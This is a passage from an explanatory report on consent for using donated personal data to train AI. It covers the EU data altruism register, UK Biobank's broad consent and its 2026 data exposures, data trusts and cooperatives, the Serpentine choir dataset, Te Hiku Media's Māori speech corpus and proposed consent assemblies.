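A hospital foundation that already shares consenting patients' scans with researchers would gain little by registering. It would get a logo, a listing in a public register and some credibility with donors in other countries, but it would take on the DGA's extra duties and still need the same consent from its patients.

The label would be more useful to a little-known organisation such as DATALOG, a new association that asks strangers for data about their lives in a city. A well-known hospital or university has less need for a European logo, because patients already trust it or know where to complain.

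This explanation fits the pattern of registrations better than the others. It explains why intermediaries, which had to register, did so in countries where altruism organisations did not, and why a new association was the first to apply. It is still an inference, and testing it would require asking charities and biobanks that considered registering why they decided against it.

### What clinical researchers thought of the scheme

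Some of these doubts predate the DGA. Between April and December 2021, when it was still a proposal, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium interviewed 14 experts for *The application of data altruism in clinical research* (2023). Eight were data protection officers or legal experts who worked with clinical trial sponsors, four sat on research ethics committees and two were clinical investigators. They came from seven EU countries and the United Kingdom. The interviewer gave them the proposed definition of data altruism and explained the scheme to those who did not know it.

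Most of them liked the idea. They thought it could make patients more willing to share their data and reduce some of the differences between national research laws. One legal expert hoped it would provide a common EU basis for research, so that researchers would not have to depend on the laws of 27 countries.

The experts were much more critical of the scheme as the proposal described it. They could not tell what the new organisations would be responsible for, or whether a company that received donated data would have to inform the donors itself. They also worried about donors withdrawing consent, and one said it would be almost impossible for a drug company to return data it had relied on to get a product approved. Another doubted that a consent form could be specific enough for the GDPR and still cover every later use.

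The ethics committee members worried that patients would carry too much responsibility for choices whose consequences they might not understand. Several interviewees expected some kinds of people to donate more than others, which would make the datasets unbalanced. An investigator feared that companies would pool donated datasets and sell them on.

A few opposed the scheme altogether because they saw no need for it. One pointed to the French Health Data Hub, which receives data from hospitals and makes them available to researchers and companies, and asked why the EU did not improve what already existed. The Leuven researchers countered that the DGA went beyond a few scattered national systems, and they saw the planned European consent form as a clear promise of harmonisation. Because the Commission has not produced the form, the sceptics' position looks stronger than it did in 2023.

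The study's fourteen volunteers cannot represent clinical research in Europe, and one researcher conducted and coded all the interviews. The volunteers were also reacting to a draft, before anyone had tried to run a recognised organisation. But they objected to how the scheme would work, and most did not dispute that patients might want to give their data. They predicted several of the difficulties that respondents to the Commission's consultation named four years later.

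### Donation outside the register

People also donate data outside the DGA framework. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, ran an app called Corona-Datenspende ("corona data donation") that let people share readings from their fitness trackers and smartwatches. The app was in use before the DGA applied, and it needed neither a register nor a European label. Unlike a new association, it was run by a national health agency, had an urgent purpose that was easy to understand, and collected data from devices people were already wearing.

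Common Voice and UK Biobank also recruited their donors without the label. In Germany, the Patient Data Protection Act lets people with health insurance make data in their electronic health records available for research. According to a report for the Commission cited in the Leuven study, this and Denmark's research system were the only two national initiatives resembling data altruism or data solidarity.

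National systems may also reduce the demand for donations. A researcher in France who can apply to the Health Data Hub for hospital records has less reason to help an altruism organisation recruit patients one by one, and the Hub's data are likely to cover many more patients. However, developers do not get a consented corpus from such systems if patients did not agree to the training. A country can therefore have few altruism organisations and still have plenty of data for research that does not require consent.

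### What people say and what they do

Opinion surveys measure how many people say they would donate data if asked, but donating takes more work than answering a survey question. To donate the records of a social media account, for example, a person usually has to request a file from the company, wait for it, find it, decide what to remove and upload it to the researchers. People can drop out at any stage because they have second thoughts or are busy.

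A large majority in a survey can still produce a small corpus, because some people drop out at each stage between saying they would donate and donating. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people say they would donate, and half of those remaining give up at each of three stages, so only seven or eight finally donate. The remedy depends on why people drop out: the scheme needs a better purpose or stronger safeguards if they refuse once they learn what the data are for, and a better tool if they give up because they cannot find a file.

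Corona-Datenspende avoided much of this because its readings came from devices that already recorded them. Much will also depend under MiDATALOG on whether donors have to fetch their own records or can authorise DATALOG to collect them. The DGA's machine-readable consent form could have helped at this stage by letting a transport company or energy supplier check a donor's permission automatically and send the data itself.

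To compare willingness with behaviour, a study has to follow the same people from the survey to the donation. Comparing a national poll with the number of registered organisations would not be enough, because most people in the poll have never received a request from a recognised organisation. Someone in Finland or Greece who would gladly give mobility data for research may not know that DATALOG exists, or may see no reason to send data about Helsinki or Athens to an association in Barcelona.

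The single registration is therefore strong evidence about the label but only weak evidence about people's willingness to donate data. In its first 20 months, the DGA's register offered developers almost no sources of donated data, whatever the public's attitude. If many recognised organisations had asked for data and few people had given any, that would be better evidence about willingness, but there have been too few organisations for that to happen.

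## What do biobanks show about consent to future AI training?

Biobanks show that many people will agree to decades of health research without knowing what it will involve, and that their agreement can reasonably cover an AI model that forecasts disease. They also show how much consent depends on the organisation that looks after the data. UK Biobank, which has supplied researchers with its volunteers' data since 2012, learned in April 2026 that people were offering the data for sale on a Chinese shopping site, and it closed its research platform for more than six months.

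### From invitation to analysis

UK Biobank used National Health Service records of names, addresses, dates of birth and general practices to invite people aged 40 to 69, according to its *Information Leaflet* (2010). This step did not depend on consent, but UK Biobank could not see anyone's medical records until they had signed up.

UK Biobank volunteers consented on a touch screen at an assessment centre. According to UK Biobank's instructions for the centres, two screens summarised the leaflet and staff invited questions. Volunteers then pressed "I agree" or "I disagree" for each of seven statements and signed on a computer pad. By signing, they also transferred to UK Biobank all property and intellectual property rights in their samples and data.

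UK Biobank encrypts names and addresses and stores them separately from the research data. Researchers receive records under code numbers, and UK Biobank can use the codes in a leaked table to trace it to a project. To make participants harder to identify, it also withholds rare occupations, usually gives locations only to the nearest square kilometre, and blurs the faces on brain scans.

An institution that wants UK Biobank's data must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Its researchers describe their project, explain why it is health-related and in the public interest, and choose the data they need. UK Biobank's staff check the application, and Ethox, an ethics centre in Oxford, reviews it. The Access Committee, part of UK Biobank's board, meets quarterly and decides on contentious research and on the use of samples that could run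 out, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*. The committee can also ask an ethics committee or a group of participants for advice.

The institution then signs a three-year contract that forbids it to sell the data or pass them on, and requires it to delete them when the contract ends. Researchers do not need separate approval from a research ethics committee, because UK Biobank's own approval covers them. A team that wants to train an AI model therefore goes through the same process as a team that wants to compare the blood pressure of smokers and non-smokers.

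In 2016 and 2017 the Access Committee began to give researchers broad datasets for exploratory work, mainly because UK Biobank now had genetic data on its participants. Previously, researchers had received a specific dataset to answer a specific question. Training a model on people's whole medical histories requires this broader access. The consent form did not need to change, since it limited the purpose of research and did not mention methods.

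For most of its history, UK Biobank let researchers download the data to their own computers. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform where they could analyse genome sequences, which were too large to download, and in 2024 it made the platform the normal way to use all its data. By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies. According to an oversight committee's report published by UK Biobank (2026), about 1,200 of those projects were still running with downloaded data in April 2026. Some 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies, according to the same report.

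### What the volunteers agreed to

According to the leaflet, the volunteers could not permit some types of health research and refuse others. Anyone who objected to genetic research, for example, had to stay out.

They also agreed to commercial use. According to the leaflet, approved users could include researchers in other countries and "in commercial companies looking for new treatments". UK Biobank interprets this permission broadly. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide UK Biobank* (2020), written for drug companies, explains that commercial medicines and diagnostics count as health-related and in the public interest, and that users keep full rights to their inventions.

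The form did not mention future technologies, but the leaflet told volunteers that researchers would analyse the samples over "the next few decades" and carry out "a very wide range of tests". A volunteer in 2008 would have expected new laboratory methods, and probably new statistical ones, without knowing which.

The leaflet was less accurate about privacy. It promised that researchers would use the data "in an anonymised form" and that nobody could trace the information back to the volunteer. UK Biobank now describes the data as pseudonymised, and the oversight committee accepted that a determined person could, with difficulty, identify a participant by combining the data with public information. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone did so without the participant's help. Even so, the volunteers agreed to a lower risk than they now face.

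Consent did not guarantee that researchers could get the data. Between 2006 and 2010, volunteers agreed to let UK Biobank access their medical records, but the government did not approve the sharing of coded GP records in England until February 2026, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). UK Biobank had also agreed not to put those records on its platform until it could check what researchers were taking out. An AI developer therefore needs the bodies that hold the records to release them, as well as volunteers' consent.

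### Did they agree to Delphi-2M?

Delphi-2M, which forecasts a person's illnesses from past diagnoses, serves a purpose very close to the one that UK Biobank volunteers accepted. They agreed to research to improve "the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness", and preventing an illness requires some idea of who is likely to get it. The developers used diagnoses, body measurements and smoking habits that volunteers knew the biobank would collect. A statistician in 2010 could have used the same records to estimate smokers' risk of lung cancer, and hardly anyone would have thought to ask the smokers for consent again.

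The finished model fits the agreement less well, because the leaflet described researchers who would analyse data and publish results. A published table of cancer risks reveals nothing about any one volunteer, but a trained model might. The oversight committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them, and it wanted an urgent review. UK Biobank lets developers share a model only if it cannot reproduce those records, so its policy depends on a test that the committee thinks needs more work.

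The committee was discussing AI models in general and did not report any leak from Delphi-2M. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters and was trained on about 400,000 histories. That is between five and six parameters per person, too few to store every history in full. It could still have memorised a few unusual ones, so its small size reduces the risk of a leak but does not rule it out.

The leaflet promised that insurers would not receive any individual's information and that taking part should not affect a volunteer's ability to get insurance. Even without that information, an insurer could use a forecasting model such as Delphi-2M to set a customer's premium from their own medical history, and that customer might be one of the volunteers. Nothing suggests that anyone has used Delphi-2M this way, but volunteers who agreed to research on disease did not clearly agree to help insurers predict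 it.

UK Biobank commissioned *Deepening UK Biobank Participant Engagement* from Involve, an organisation that works on public participation. Involve recorded concerns about relying on the broad consent participants gave at recruitment when researchers apply "new technological analysis". It also noted that independent reviewers of UK Biobank's funding had criticised the lack of participant involvement. These concerns do not show that participants object to AI, and Involve saw little short-term risk to their trust.

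The evidence suggests that biobank consent can cover future AI training, within limits. Participants agreed to the research that produced Delphi-2M, and their consent covered research by companies and by methods they could not foresee. They did not clearly agree to every later use of the model, and consent wording written in 2006 could not have told them that a model might carry traces of their records.

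### When developers pool old datasets

Consent weakens further when a developer combines datasets from several sources. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* examines this process in models that learn from brain recordings and can then be adapted to many tasks. Until recently, a developer who wanted to detect epileptic seizures needed recordings in which experts had marked each seizure. These recordings were of little use for anything else, so research stayed close to what patients had expected.

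Developers of brain foundation models do not need those labels. They hide part of a recording and train the model to fill the gap, and it learns general patterns of brain activity from any available recordings. One typical epilepsy detector learned from about 80 hours of recordings, while a foundation model called BrainWave learned from more than 40,000. To reach that scale, developers use whatever archives they can find.

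One of the most popular collections of brain recordings comes from over 14,000 patients at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. Emotiv, which sells brain-sensing devices for consumer wellness and market research, trained a model on this collection and on data from its own customers, who had accepted its terms of service. The trained model can't be separated into one part under the hospital's rules and another under the company's.

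The paper gives a hypothetical example of how such a model could be reused, in which each step is already possible. A university team trains a model on old medical recordings for use in diagnosis and, in keeping with open science, publishes it. A surveillance company downloads it and builds a product that monitors employees' stress and attention. The patients agreed to medical research and the university did medical research, but the recordings still contributed to workplace surveillance.

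The paper recommends that new consent forms state plainly that developers may train general-purpose models, including for commercial and non-medical uses. For old datasets, developers should check the original terms and leave out data whose donors never considered such training, unless they obtain further authorisation or have a strong justification. If a model's datasets have different terms, the strictest should apply to the whole model for now.

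The last rule is sensible but would probably not work as intended. A developer with 20 datasets, one of them limited to research on treatments, has little reason to accept that limit for the entire model when it would be easier to drop the dataset. That would still respect the donors, but it would reduce the corpus, and patients with rare conditions might be among the first to disappear from it.

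UK Biobank is partly protected against this kind of pooling, because researchers who can work only on its platform cannot copy its records into a larger collection elsewhere. But researchers downloaded copies before 2024, and they may bring outside data onto the platform. The oversight committee recommended that UK Biobank control what enters the platform as well as what leaves it.

### The data exposures of 2026

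In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank data online. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had uploaded participants' records with it. One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). Delphi-2M was trained on the same kind of records. UK Biobank said the records contained no names, and suspended a major US university over one researcher's carelessness.

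Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that people in such datasets are often vulnerable to re-identification even without names, and that UK Biobank had played down the importance of the leaks. For example, someone who knows the dates when a neighbour broke a hip and had a heart attack may need little else to identify the neighbour's record. UK Biobank is right that there are no known victims, but someone who found a neighbour's record this way would have no reason to report it.

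The same month, the campaign group medConfidential also objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank seemed to have no system for checking what researchers took off the platform, and that nobody independent had assessed the arrangements.

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, told UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, and some also mentioned other biobanks, including the US government's All of Us programme. Three listings appeared to offer participants' records, one of them for all 500,000 participants.

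The sellers got the data without hacking. In two of the cases, according to the hospitals involved, someone who was not registered on a project used a colleague's login. The platform blocked downloads of files that UK Biobank had supplied, but let researchers download files they had made themselves, since they needed their results. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the tables of records and exported them as results. No system checked whether results files contained individual records.

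Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. Much of this account relies on statements from the hospitals that UK Biobank could not independently verify. An independent risk expert who worked with the oversight committee concluded that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and promised not to reopen it without a way to check downloads. Its chief executive, Collins, planned a gradual return from September (*UKB-RAP*, 2026), but the platform did not reopen then. By late October an independent security company had approved the platform, but the government and the NHS data authorities had not, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026). The University of Manchester has invited researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users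 Dec meeting*, 2026).

At first, researchers will not be able to download any results, which would include trained models. UK Biobank then plans to have staff check downloads by hand, and to introduce an automated system in 2027. Its plans describe searching the files that researchers want to take out for individual records. That would catch the method used in April, but a model's parameters don't look like patient records. Checking a model would mean trying to extract records from it, which is slower and less conclusive.

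Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the sale to argue that biobanks should oversee data continuously rather than rely on a review before access. All the hospitals that UK Biobank banned had passed the review, which supports their argument. Closer supervision has drawbacks for research, and a researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, praised the oversight committee for not treating every scientist as a risk. Continuous oversight also works best while the data and the model stay on the platform.

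### What the withdrawals show

The sale gave participants a reason to reconsider their consent, but very few withdrew. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 of them between 28 April and 7 May. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw, and 158 of those had confirmed, about one in every 2,700 people contacted. Another 109 were undecided. Most of those who confirmed chose the fullest form of withdrawal, which ends all future use of their data.

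Earlier news stories had led to similar numbers of withdrawals. Thirty-one participants left after reports that insurance companies had used the data, and 166 left after reports about access by researchers in China, which the original leaflet allowed in general terms. Those 166 were more than the number who had confirmed their withdrawal a month after the sale.

These figures suggest that most participants still accept the arrangement, or at least do not object enough to leave. They are little evidence of participants' views on AI training, because UK Biobank's letters concerned stolen data. Some participants will not have read the letter, and some who disliked what happened may have stayed because they value the research. A low withdrawal rate is much weaker evidence than a high rate of agreement would be, because people who do nothing count as staying.

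### Broad consent or asking again

Dynamic consent would let UK Biobank ask its participants directly about AI, a question the 2006 form left open. A participant could then accept a model that forecasts disease but refuse one for drug marketing. UK Biobank's original rules did not let participants choose between types of research in this way.

If UK Biobank needed new consent for every new use of its data, it would lose at least 76,000 of the roughly 500,000 people who joined, or 15%, even if everyone it could ask agreed. About 57,000 have died, another 10,000 have asked not to be contacted but still allow research on their data, and UK Biobank has no valid contact details for about 9,000.

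Records of participants who have died are especially important for a model like Delphi-2M because they show how a life's illnesses ended. A model trained only on people who could still respond to consent requests would learn less about fatal disease. Broad consent avoids this problem because volunteers agreed that their data could be used after their death. Dynamic consent could do the same if biobanks asked participants in advance how to treat their data once they could no longer respond.

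UK Biobank would also need to choose between an opt-out for each new project, which would keep nearly everyone's data available, and an opt-in, which would limit the data to people who reply. About 112,000 of the participants UK Biobank contacted in the spring had no valid email address and were sent letters. An online system might lose many of them, adding to the existing bias in who takes part.

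Asking participants to consent to each project would also delay researchers, and UK Biobank has approved more projects than any participant could read about. It would be more practical to combine broad consent with new questions about unexpected uses, an approach the EDPB describes. UK Biobank could ask again before anyone released a trained model outside the platform or used the data for general-purpose AI. A committee would still have to make a rule for participants who could not reply.

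Telling participants before the media does also matters. The government announced the sale in Parliament five days before UK Biobank began emailing participants, and those who heard from the media first were the angriest. The oversight committee found that this delay caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. Direct messages then improved the tone of participants' replies. This is some evidence that regular contact would help keep trust, although UK Biobank measured the change during a crisis and did not compare groups.

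### What biobanks had that data altruism organisations lack

The Department of Health, the Medical Research Council, the Scottish Government and the medical charity Wellcome funded and set up UK Biobank, and funders still sit on its board. Work began in 2003, and researchers could not use the data until 2012. A new data altruism organisation would need a sponsor willing to wait as long.

UK Biobank operates on a much larger scale than an association like DATALOG. Wellcome gave £20 million for the research platform alone, enough to cover the Commission's estimated running costs for a data intermediary for more than 80 years. UK Biobank has about 300 staff, according to its *The world’s most comprehensive biomedical dataset*, and estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time workers just to check researchers' downloads by hand. DATALOG will have far fewer downloads to check, but it will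 still need someone able to check them, because unchecked downloads can lead to incidents like the April sale.

Recruitment was easier for UK Biobank than it would be for most organisations. The NHS had a list of nearly everyone in the right age group, and an invitation to a medical study that the NHS supported was easy to trust. After one visit, participants did not have to do anything more for UK Biobank to keep receiving their hospital records. A recognised data altruism organisation has no list like the NHS's, and the EU label does not entitle it to one.

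UK Biobank also has an Access Committee, which can reject a project that fits the wording of the consent form but would surprise participants, and can ask some of them what they think. The committee therefore continues to interpret participants' broad consent after they sign the form. The DGA does not require recognised organisations to have a committee to judge doubtful cases.

UK Biobank's funding and committees did not prevent the exposures of 2026, but they allowed it to trace the records, ban the hospitals, write to 425,000 people and publish an account of what went wrong. A small organisation with a few thousand donors would be a less tempting target, but it might not discover a leak.

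## Can a data trust or cooperative decide for its members?

A data trust or cooperative can negotiate for its members and turn developers away, but under the GDPR it probably cannot consent to AI training on their behalf. Two projects have come closest to collective decisions about AI training, one with British choir recordings and the other with Māori speech. Neither is a trust in the legal sense, and they rely on contracts, licences and control of the files.

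Supporters of collective bodies argue that individual consent is weak. If one of the people whose records trained Delphi-2M had refused, the model would have been almost identical, so one person has almost no bargaining power. Most people also cannot assess every use of their data. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) gives the example of social media users, who would have to study long terms when they join a site and again whenever the terms change. Many accept anyway because they would otherwise lose touch with a community. A body acting for 100,000 people could pay someone to read the terms once, and if it refused them, the company would get none of those people's data.

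### How a trust differs from a cooperative

In a trust, a settlor contributes something of value, a trustee holds and manages it, and a beneficiary receives the benefit. In Delacroix and Lawrence's design for data trusts, data subjects are usually both settlors and beneficiaries. They pool their rights over their data, and an independent trustee exercises those rights according to the trust's terms. One trust might offer its members' supermarket loyalty card records to medical researchers, while another might look for the highest price. People could choose between trusts and switch if they changed their minds.

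The trustee has a fiduciary duty, which requires undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries. This is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A trustee can receive a salary but cannot profit from the trust or let other interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If beneficiaries sue, the trustee has to prove that its conduct was proper, and a court can enforce the trust. An AI company could not be the trustee of data it wanted to train on, because it would also owe loyalty to its shareholders.

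Lawyers disagree about whether data can be held in trust. A legal report commissioned by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that it cannot, because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, and that almost any right can be held this way. When solicitors hold clients' money in trust, for example, they hold a right to payment from a bank. If this is correct, a data trust is possible, but it can only be as strong as the rights that data protection law gives its members.

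A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each and elect a board. Members could therefore approve a use that a cautious trustee would refuse even if most beneficiaries wanted it. A trust's terms can also require the trustee to consult beneficiaries continually, which Delacroix and Lawrence compare to a cooperative with fiduciary duties added. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats trusts, cooperatives and ordinary contracts as tools for different purposes and does not rank them.

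### What the GDPR lets people delegate

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people appoint a body to act for them, but only for some of their rights. The body must be non-profit, have public-interest objectives and be active in data protection, so a cooperative that paid out profits to its members would not qualify.

| What the member wants to do | Can a body do it under Article 80? |
|---|---|
| Complain to a data protection authority | Yes |
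| Take the authority or the data user to court | Yes |
| Claim compensation | Where national law allows it |
| Get a copy of their data, move it or have it deleted | Not covered |
| Consent to AI training | Not covered |

A trustee would most need the rights to move and delete data. Delacroix and Lawrence explain that a trust has bargaining power only if it can send its members' data to organisations it approves of and withdraw it from those it does not. They want legislators to let trustees exercise these rights, and think national laws allowing this would be unlikely to breach EU law.

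The absence of these rights from Article 80 may matter less in practice than it seems. British solicitors often request copies of clients' data for them, and California's privacy law expressly allows authorised agents to make requests. But an agent cannot do more than the member could. Members have no right to deletion if a company's legitimate interest in keeping the data outweighs theirs, and they can move only data they provided themselves, under consent or a contract.

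Consent is harder to delegate. Delacroix and Lawrence hope that trusts will offer researchers "pre-authorised" data, with consent negotiated collectively, but GDPR consent has to come from the data subject. The DGA's definition of data cooperatives is consistent with this. Under it, cooperatives negotiate terms for their members and help them make informed choices before the members themselves consent.

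A trust could work within this limit if its members gave broad consent when they joined and the trustee then judged each project. The trustee could narrow what members had agreed to but could not widen it.

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, also separates the two decisions. Account holders choose which research projects receive their data, while members vote on the cooperative's affairs. Salus Coop, a health data cooperative in Barcelona, lets people take part in decisions as a community, according to the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021).

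### Early attempts

Organisations have used the name "data trust" for very different arrangements. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an "urban data trust" to oversee data collection in the streets of a new waterfront district. Passers-by would not have pooled rights or appointed a trustee, so the trust would have been more like a regulator than a legal trust. Sidewalk Labs cancelled the whole project in May 2020, before the trust existed.

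The ODI's pilots, which finished in 2019, explored how organisations could share data with each other, for example about food waste and the illegal wildlife trade. Involve studied how these pilots would make decisions and found limits to how far trusts could standardise the process. Each would have to work out who its stakeholders were, what they wanted and how to hold decision-makers to account. That makes trusts laborious to copy, because a second trust cannot simply adopt the first one's rules.

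The ODI later acknowledged, in *Data trusts in 2020*, that other people used the term to mean a way for individuals to appoint someone to decide for them. The Data Trusts Initiative (DTI), a research programme based on Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal, uses it in this sense. DTI's *Response to DGA consultation* (2021) describes a trust in which people pool their legal rights and trustees decide how others may use the data. DTI went on to fund pilots, including one on general practice records and one in the English fishing port of Brixham.

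In an essay on trust law, Porcaro (2021) warns against the growing use of the term "data trust" and argues that the idea cannot meaningfully protect communities from exploitation. This criticism applies most clearly to bodies like the one planned for Toronto, whose name suggested a duty of loyalty that nobody would have owed. Delacroix and Lawrence's trustee would owe that duty, but would still depend on rights that the law only partly allows people to delegate.

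In 2021, the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects or worked on related topics. Existing projects performed many of a data trust's functions but struggled to perform all of them. The respondents were generally optimistic about data trusts, although people who work in a field are more likely than others to believe in it.

### The choirs and their intermediary

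The Serpentine, a public art institution in London, tried a collective approach with data that people recorded to train AI. For an exhibition called *The Call*, which ran from October 2024 to February 2025, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs singing from it. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI helped them train models that generate choral singing. Serpentine's *Data Card* lists 483 recordings, about 240 gigabytes of audio.

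*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers tried to find out what the singers wanted. The Serpentine's curators, lawyers and an independent data steward formed what they called a trusted data intermediary. The steward, Ding, was the choirs' main contact and explained in online meetings how the models worked. Singers from all 15 choirs then answered a survey about the use of their recordings.

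Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people training models on the same recordings. Ding and colleagues conclude that being open about data practices can reduce distrust. Familiarity could also explain the gap, because the singers had met the artists and sung their music, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a single yes-or-no choice at the time of recording would have hidden the difference. Of the respondents, 92% wanted credit for their choir, compared with 34% who wanted it for themselves.

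The organisers then used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement, to ask about future uses. Participants voted on statements describing possible users and purposes, and the software sorted them into three groups. Two groups opposed sharing the recordings publicly or using them for profit, while the third was more relaxed. Still, 90% of voters agreed that people who followed the licence terms should have access, and about 80% supported non-commercial sharing that credited the choirs. Only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted.

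The intermediary is backed by a company that can sign contracts, and it relies on two documents. In a performance rights agreement, the singers use their rights as performers to set terms for later uses. In a data rights mandate, soloists, whose voices could identify them, authorise the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights. Delacroix and Lawrence thought the GDPR did not yet support this kind of delegation, but the project's lawyers evidently considered it worth trying under British law. Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "Trust" in quotation marks, and the arrangement depends on contracts and a mandate rather than a trustee's duty.

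Serpentine (2025) licenses the recordings for non-commercial artistic, educational, research and private use. Commercial use requires permission from the intermediary, which can refuse or set conditions. Users may not pass the recordings on or extract a soloist's voice, and they must release any model they publish under a licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use. These terms are stricter than the open licence that Ding and colleagues had suggested for the recordings, and so closer to what the two cautious groups wanted.

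The licence is weaker once a user has trained a model. If the licence ends, the user must delete every copy of the recordings, but the deletion clause does not mention models. People who have received a published model can also keep using it, because its open licence is irrevocable.

The singers therefore influenced the terms, but they do not vote on each request. If a company asked to train a commercial singing model, the intermediary would decide, using the survey and the poll as guidance. The singers knew from the start that the recordings would train AI, so their consent is much clearer than that of UK Biobank's participants. For later users, the singers' consent depends on how faithfully the intermediary interprets it.

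### Te Hiku Media's speech corpus

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, has been archiving its broadcasts since 1990 and wanted software to transcribe them. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the station first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, because it also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and recorded over 200,000 phrases, about 300 hours of speech.

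They gave their recordings under a Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, licence. It is almost the opposite of Common Voice's copyright waiver, because it commits Te Hiku to using the data only for the benefit of Māori people.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* explains that the station refuses open access because many Māori lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so publishing the tools and data would mostly help others and would amount to a new, digital colonisation. Te Hiku does let outside software use its language tools through a programming interface. According to Kukutai (2024), users must sign a legally binding agreement and may not use the interface for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data or to build their own Māori corpora.

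Te Hiku's control extends to the finished models. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024), Leoni, Steven and colleagues at the station report that the training corpus grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. By 2026 the system was 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixed Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

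One new version of the model had a lower error rate but handled the local dialect worse. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen). Earlier versions had transcribed the word correctly, but this one sometimes split such words into nonsense. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the Far North, and its language specialists refused to release a model that misrepresented how those tribes speak. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the problem. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of recordings from the Kōrero Māori project, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages.

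The donors had agreed to help build speech recognition, and the faulty model was a speech recognition model, so an organisation that only collected consent would have had no reason to stop it. The specialists, however, had the authority to judge whether the model served the people it was for.

Not every speaker in Te Hiku's corpus agreed to AI training. The Kōrero Māori donors did, but people the station interviewed in the 1990s could not have, because the technology hardly existed for their language. For them, the station's accountability to its community takes the place of individual consent. Many Māori may think this appropriate, since they regard the language as held in common, but it would not satisfy the GDPR's definition of consent.

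The model may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Te Hiku had spent 30 years gathering recordings and building trust (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). Its donors share a language, an aim and a history that make loyalty to the organisation reasonable. Users of a photo-sharing site, for example, have little of this in common.

### Consent assemblies

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for strangers to give consent collectively. A company or regulator would ask for permission to use data for a stated purpose, and a randomly chosen "consent assembly" would decide for everyone affected. A data protection authority could run the assembly. The idea comes from citizens' assemblies, such as those in Ireland on abortion and same-sex marriage.

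The organisers would invite a random sample of perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people. Those who accepted would enter a lottery weighted so that the 30 to 200 members matched the population in characteristics such as age, gender and income. Organisers might also balance members' attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups at particular risk. The weighting would correct only for characteristics the organisers measured, so people who accepted might still differ in other ways from those who didn't.

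Members would hear from the company, independent lawyers and technical experts, then discuss the request in small groups and as a whole. They could accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions, such as a time limit or a restriction to certain kinds of company. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, so 26 opponents in an assembly of 100 could block a use. A new assembly with different members would meet if the technology or the law changed.

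In an imagined case from the proposal, a start-up offers to pay several platforms to train AI on images that their users uploaded years earlier. Asking each person is impossible because some users have deleted their accounts and many pictures show people who never had one. The assembly, which includes both users and non-users, refuses because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed to the platforms' terms. Nobody has tried this method, so the example illustrates how it would work but does not predict how a real assembly would vote.

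Kyi and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with the GDPR, which requires each person to make a specific choice. They suggest that assemblies could instead set recommended defaults that individuals accept or change, or that legislators could recognise an assembly's decision as a separate legal ground. People who disagreed with a decision could opt out. Those who had not taken part would be included by default, so a corpus gathered this way would have democratic approval but not individual consent.

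### Members who disagree

A collective decision binds or affects people who voted against it. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that dissenters can move to another trust, and a cooperative can let members decide project by project, as MIDATA does. Both options protect the individual but weaken the group, because a trust or cooperative whose members can leave or opt out at any time cannot promise a developer a fixed amount of data.

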